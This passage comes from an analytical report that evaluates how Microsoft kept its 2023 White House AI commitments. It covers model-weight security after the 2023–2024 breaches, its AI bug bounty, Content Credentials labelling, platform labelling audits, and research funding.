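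Microsoft lost one point because Phi-4's published safety evaluations don't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That may be a little harsh, since the commitment is to report the evaluations a company has "conducted". If Microsoft never ran these tests on Phi-4, it had nothing to report, and the failure lies in its testing. The other lost point is more straightforward, because the commitment explicitly calls for a discussion of societal risks such as fairness and bias, and Wang and colleagues found none for Phi-4.

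The Phi-4 score also doesn't cover the "Transparency Notes" that Microsoft adds to OpenAI's documentation for models such as GPT-4. These notes describe the models' uses, limitations and possible biases.

### Encrypted weights and access controls

Microsoft told Heikkilä that it encrypts its model weights and applies strong identity and access controls when it deploys highly capable models. It also cited its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme launched in November 2023.

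Most of this repeats what Microsoft promised a year earlier. In its July 2023 pledges, it said it would encrypt weights in storage and in transit "where applicable" and "continue to employ" strong identity and access control. The word "continue" means some of these protections existed before the commitments. Only the Secure Future Initiative was new, and Microsoft presented it as a response to the growing scale of cyberattacks on its customers and itself.

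Microsoft scored two out of three points for weight security, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both points are based on Microsoft's paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. In it, Microsoft says it currently encrypts weights, but the footnote for that claim leads to its own July 2023 pledge, the same promise being assessed. The claim may well be true, but no outsider has confirmed it.

The second point, for limiting access to weights to the people who need it, has even weaker support. Wang and colleagues awarded it on the grounds that Microsoft has strong access controls for its AI technology and logs access requests to spot anything unusual. But the logging passage in Microsoft's paper is about who may enter its data centres. Microsoft does claim strong access control for its "AI environments", but it doesn't say how many people can reach the weights or how it decides who they are.

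Microsoft lost the remaining point because it described no programme for detecting insider threats to Phi or its AI services. That deduction may be too strict. In the same paper, Microsoft says that it monitors its AI environments for "both external and internal threats" and that insider-threat monitoring protects its cloud infrastructure. Neither statement describes a programme, but Microsoft earned the other two points with statements that are hardly more detailed.

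Microsoft's Phi models are a poor test of weight security because Microsoft publishes their weights, and the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" ones. The most valuable weights Microsoft had to protect in 2024 were probably OpenAI's, since OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### The breaches of 2023 and 2024

Encryption in storage and in transit protects model weights from someone who steals a disk or taps a network cable, but not from an intruder who passes as an authorised user, because the system will decrypt the files for that person. The security of the weights therefore depends heavily on Microsoft's identity controls, which failed badly twice in the year around the commitments.

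In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems made it work for government and business accounts too.

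The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private-sector experts, investigated the intrusion and concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (April 2024) that it was preventable. The Board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. The State Department discovered the theft and told Microsoft, which hadn't noticed it. Microsoft also never established how the hackers got the key. It published a likely explanation in September 2023 but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

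By then Microsoft had disclosed another breach. In January 2024 it announced that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, a login check beyond the password. They used the account to reach the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. In March Microsoft said the hackers had used what they stole to get into some of its source code and internal systems.

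In May 2024 Microsoft expanded the Secure Future Initiative, told staff to put security above other priorities and tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Microsoft's mention of the initiative to Heikkilä a month later was accurate, but the breaches and the Board's report explain the initiative's growth far better than the White House commitments do.

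These failures are only indirect evidence about the security of Microsoft's model weights. The Board examined email and identity systems, and Microsoft says it applies stricter controls to highly capable models. No theft of model weights from Microsoft is publicly known, but one might have gone unnoticed, since a customer had to tell Microsoft about the 2023 intrusion. The failures also weaken any assumption that the weights are secure because Microsoft has a good general reputation in security, since whoever controls a company's login systems may be able to reach much else.

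The record since then is mixed. In July 2025 hackers broke into many organisations' servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, through flaws that Microsoft's first patches had not fully fixed. The servers belonged to customers, so the attacks are stronger evidence about Microsoft's software than about its own network. But Microsoft reports that in 2025 it adopted incident-response plans for 13 topics. It has also joined Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software as AI makes flaws easier to find. The Board can't judge whether the overhaul has worked, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

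### The AI bug bounty

Microsoft launched a bug bounty for AI in October 2023, three months after signing the commitments. It began with the AI features of the Bing search engine and paid up to $15,000 for a flaw, compared with up to $100,000 in Microsoft's cloud bounties and $250,000 in its platform bounties. The timing suggests that the commitment may have prompted the bounty, but Microsoft already ran bounties for other products and attributed the new one to recent investments and lessons, including an AI research challenge.

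Wang and colleagues give Microsoft both points for outside reporting of flaws, one for the AI bounty and one for a bounty on its Copilot assistant. The Copilot programme follows Microsoft's "safe harbor" policy, which offers legal protection to researchers who report flaws in good faith. Wang and colleagues note that fear of legal action can keep researchers from testing AI systems at all.

Stein-Perlman was less impressed, telling Transformer in July 2024 that the bounties at Microsoft, Google and Meta technically met the commitment but left out important safety problems, such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. A bounty could pay someone for finding a way to read another user's chats but might not pay for getting the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

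Both assessments can be right because the White House text gave companies a choice. They promised either to reward reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. A jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions is clearly an unsafe behaviour, but a company that takes the second option doesn't have to pay for reports of it. The rubric has a separate indicator for each option, and they cover only whether the programmes exist, so a bounty that excludes jailbreaks can still get full marks.

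Jailbreaks are clearly valuable to Microsoft, because members of the Frontier Model Forum now exchange collections of them, but it is less clear whether the company pays outsiders who find them. The move from Bing to Copilot widened the range of products, but it doesn't show that Microsoft now pays for jailbreaks. The total of more than 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center in 2025 doesn't show this either, since the centre handles reports about all of Microsoft's products.

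## Did Microsoft label AI-made content and fund research on harms to society?

Microsoft told Heikkilä that images made with DALL-E 3 automatically carry provenance metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. Metadata in this format are called Content Credentials. Microsoft also cited three research efforts: $20 million in computing credits for a national research resource, a programme that gives academics access to AI models, and 24 fellows who work on AI and society.

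### How Content Credentials work

In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft describe the system and its weak points. An AI-made image goes through roughly these steps:

1. A service such as Designer generates the image.
2. The service writes a record, called a manifest, which can state that AI made the image, which tool made it and when. The manifest also holds a hash, a short code computed from the file that comes out differently if anyone changes the file. The service signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches it to the image.
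3. A checking tool reads the manifest, confirms that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and computes the hash again. If anyone has altered the image or the manifest since the signing, the check fails.
4. Someone takes a screenshot, which is a new file with no manifest, or uploads the image to a platform that strips metadata. The checking tool then has nothing to read.

The last step is easy and often innocent. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, mentions the same two ways of losing the record. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is real. A valid credential proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could still have lied about what it shows.

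An encoder adds a watermark by changing the pixels or the sound so slightly that people don't notice, and a decoder can detect the pattern later, even in many altered copies. But a watermark holds little information, the decoder sometimes makes mistakes, and skilled attackers can remove the pattern. Young and colleagues cite recent methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, so Heikkilä's 2024 caveat that watermarking was still unreliable remains true. Microsoft watermarks synthetic speech made with its "personal voice" feature.

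Metadata alone can satisfy the White House text, but the text also called for "robust mechanisms". Signed metadata are robust against forgery, because a forger would need a trusted signer's key, but they are easy to remove.

### Where Microsoft adds them

The fullest list of products is in a letter from about May 2024 to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked technology companies about deceptive AI in elections. Microsoft said it added Content Credentials to all images from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot, and to those that business customers generate through its Azure OpenAI service. It had also released a public checking tool, Content Integrity Check, and was piloting a second tool that let political campaigns, election authorities and some newsrooms sign their own authentic material.

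This supports the July 2024 account and goes further than Microsoft's original plan. In its July 2023 pledges, Microsoft named only Designer and Bing Image Creator and expected to finish the engineering by the end of that year. It had already announced the plan at its developer conference in May 2023, two months before the White House event, so the commitments didn't start the labelling, though they may have helped to widen the list of products.

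Warner had also asked whether Microsoft's licence terms require other companies to keep such labels when they build its tools into their own products. Microsoft didn't address this. The omission matters for the Azure service, because its customers could strip the metadata before passing the images on to their own users.

Wang and colleagues give Microsoft all four points for this commitment. Fourteen of the 16 companies get full marks, so the score barely distinguishes Microsoft from the rest. Several of them got full marks by default because their main models produce no sound or images. Microsoft could have too, since Phi-4 produces only text, but Wang and colleagues looked at its actual labelling, so its score is more informative than most of the others.

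However, one of the four points has odd support. The promise was to develop a tool that tells people whether content came from the company's own system. Wang and colleagues credit Microsoft with Content Credentials Verify, but in their table for Adobe, they credit Adobe with developing what appears to be the same tool. Microsoft probably deserves the point anyway, for Content Integrity Check.

### Tests on LinkedIn and other platforms

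None of the four indicators covers whether anyone sees a label. Microsoft has the most control over this on LinkedIn, the social network it owns. Microsoft told Warner that LinkedIn was starting to label images and videos that contain C2PA metadata, first in the main feed and later elsewhere, including in advertisements. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, lists LinkedIn among nine platforms that say they look for such signals, which generators attach to content when they make it.

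Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran its first test in autumn 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, where it labelled 55% correctly, so LinkedIn must have done worse on those. LinkedIn did not respond to Indicator's requests for comment.

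The Washington Post also tested platforms in 2025, with an AI-made video that carried Content Credentials. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. LinkedIn apparently showed nothing, though it had promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI-made video.

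In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn labelled 67%, tied with Pinterest for the highest rate. That September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar experiment on four platforms. The researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, uploaded the 17 resulting files from empty accounts, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

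| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the second test used more tools and far fewer files. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of tools may explain some of it.

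LinkedIn may not be mainly to blame for the AI-made content it failed to label. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports that LinkedIn labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the March audit. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its AI site, which would leave LinkedIn with none to read. If OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's tools each supplied a third of the test files, a platform that labelled every file from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta would score 67%. This explanation is only a guess, and Indicator also found that the device used for the upload affected the result.

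Neither experiment used a Microsoft image generator. OpenAI's files are the nearest substitute, since Microsoft's tools ran on OpenAI's image model and attach the same kind of metadata. Judging by those files, a picture from Designer would probably get a label on LinkedIn if its metadata were still intact, but it might not on other platforms. In the September experiment, Instagram and X labelled both OpenAI files, TikTok labelled neither, and YouTube, which was given only the video, did not label it.

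Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original provenance signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect, including Google's SynthID watermark. So a labelled picture saved from one platform and posted on another will often lose its metadata. Microsoft can't fix this alone, but it could make LinkedIn keep the full record and let users download it, as Young and colleagues recommend that platforms do.

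### Whether labels solve the problem

Bommasani raised a more basic doubt in Heikkilä's article, asking whether a technical fix of this kind addresses the social concern that people will be deceived.

The evidence on the worst cases is discouraging. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 public posts on four platforms, most of them found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and elections. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes they identified. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some of these posts may have come from tools that add no metadata, and others may have lost their metadata. People who want to deceive have good reason to choose such a tool or to remove the metadata by taking a screenshot.

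Labels can also mislead. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite some studies in which labels helped people recognise AI-made content, and others in which labels made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images or trust misleading AI images that had no label. This misplaced trust is a particular problem for a system that misses a third or more of the images it should catch.

Young and colleagues give an example of how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker takes a genuine news photograph and uses an AI tool to change one trivial detail, and the tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. If a platform then displays only a short "AI" label, the attacker has discredited a real photograph. Showing the original picture and marking the edited area would largely defeat the trick.

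To test how far combining methods would help, they also worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (a stored code for finding similar files). In 20 of them, the checker could say with high confidence that the file was exactly what the signer had issued. Some combinations are much more common than others, so this doesn't mean that the method works a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no usable result until many more tools adopt C2PA.

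All 20 depend on a C2PA manifest, either attached to the file or recovered from a database using a watermark. Recovery works only if the hash still matches, so a watermark could restore the manifest of an image that had lost its metadata but was otherwise unchanged. A screenshot or a resized copy would get a less certain result, which Young and colleagues advise against showing to the public.

They mention an internal Microsoft analysis, which found that each method's expected benefit in reducing actual harm was low for some categories of risk. They don't name the categories, but this is an unusually frank finding from a company that co-founded the main standard. It supports Bommasani's doubt, though labels can still help honest users and newsrooms show where their pictures come from.

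Laws are now replacing part of the voluntary promise. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, with four extra months for systems already on the market. From January 2027, California is due to require large platforms to detect provenance data and, where technically feasible, to keep it. The current system most often fails in how platforms handle this data.

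### Credits, grants and fellows

The largest sum in Microsoft's claims about research is $20 million for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government effort to give academic and non-profit researchers more computing power. The National Science Foundation launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and outside partners. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, along with access to leading models. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported the same sum.

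The pledge was real, but it was for AI research in general, so a project on faster drug discovery could use the credits as easily as one on discrimination. Researchers can spend the credits only on Microsoft's own services, and they probably cost Microsoft less than their face value. On its page for applicants, Microsoft says that it "has offered" the $20 million, but that wording doesn't show how much researchers have used.

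A later call for projects gives the clearest sign of where Microsoft wanted such credits to go. The University of Central Florida's notice *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) says the call offered up to $3.5 million in credits each for up to three "grand challenge" projects. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships* lists the topics as drug discovery, new materials, and chip design with "trustworthy agentic systems". None of these is research on harms to society, although the last might produce something useful about reliable AI agents.

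The three projects would receive at most $10.5 million. If that came out of the original $20 million pledge, more than half of the pledge could have gone to science and engineering. If it was new money, Microsoft gave more than it had promised, but not for the purpose of the seventh commitment. Either way, the credits fit the eighth commitment, on society's great challenges, much better than the seventh.

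The second claim concerns Accelerating Foundation Models Research, which gives academics access to AI models through Azure. Its purpose is closer to the commitment, because Microsoft wanted researchers to study the models' "sociotechnical implications" as well as new applications. But the programme already existed when Microsoft signed. In its July 2023 paper, Microsoft called the programme a success and promised to increase investment in it and to include researchers at institutions that serve minorities. To show that it had kept this promise, Microsoft would need to report how much the investment grew and how much of it went to research on risks.

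The same paper says that Microsoft was already discussing the NAIRR pilot with the National Science Foundation, and the company had supported the idea of a national computing resource for years. The commitments therefore can't have given Microsoft the idea, though they may have encouraged it to settle on a sum.

The 24 fellows are the part of Microsoft's account most relevant to societal risk, because they study AI and society. But the number of fellows is weak evidence, since it doesn't show what they found, whether they were free to criticise Microsoft's products, or whether any product changed as a result of their work.

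Microsoft's own study of provenance is better evidence that the company does research of this kind, because it is public and its conclusions are inconvenient for the company. For the study, staff in an internal programme on longer-term AI safety spent several months of 2025 looking for weaknesses in methods that Microsoft promotes. But the study appeared 18 months after the July 2024 account, so it can't support what Microsoft said then.

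### Three points out of four

Wang and colleagues give Microsoft three of the four points for societal-risk research. Two are for Azure tools that help customers with safety and privacy, and the third is for working with Thorn, a child-protection group, against child sexual abuse material. These activities are useful, but they are mostly not research. None of the three points is for the credits, the academic programme or the fellows.

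The rubric also has no indicator for bias, although the commitment's title lists bias and discrimination first among the risks to study. All four indicators come from a later sentence. Wang and colleagues even denied Adobe the point for safety research because its work was on fairness. Microsoft's 75% therefore doesn't measure whether it kept its promise to study bias and discrimination.

Microsoft lost its fourth point because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had empowered a trust and safety team. They did not count the company's responsible-AI council as evidence. Only Google and Inflection earned this point.

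Microsoft's staffing record is mixed. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, while keeping its central Office of Responsible AI. The layoffs didn't break the commitments, which came four months later. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report put the number of people working on responsible AI at more than 400, up from about 350. The growth counts in Microsoft's favour, but the total includes people who do this work only part of the time, and it doesn't show how much authority any of them have.

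### Wildfires, climate and public education

For the eighth commitment, Microsoft cited the use of AI in wildfire response and in mapping how climate change affects vulnerable populations. Wang and colleagues give Microsoft two of three points for this commitment, but they base the score on a philanthropic health-research programme and training in AI skills instead.

The point Microsoft did not earn was for helping citizens understand AI, and none of the other 15 companies earned it either. Wang and colleagues considered only a Microsoft video series with the comedian Trevor Noah and dismissed it as a one-off. That seems harsh, because Microsoft had told Warner about a deepfake-awareness campaign in all 27 EU countries, a Minecraft game that teaches children to spot unreliable information, and grants with OpenAI for AI education. The grants came from a $2 million fund, and C2PA was one of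 the recipients.
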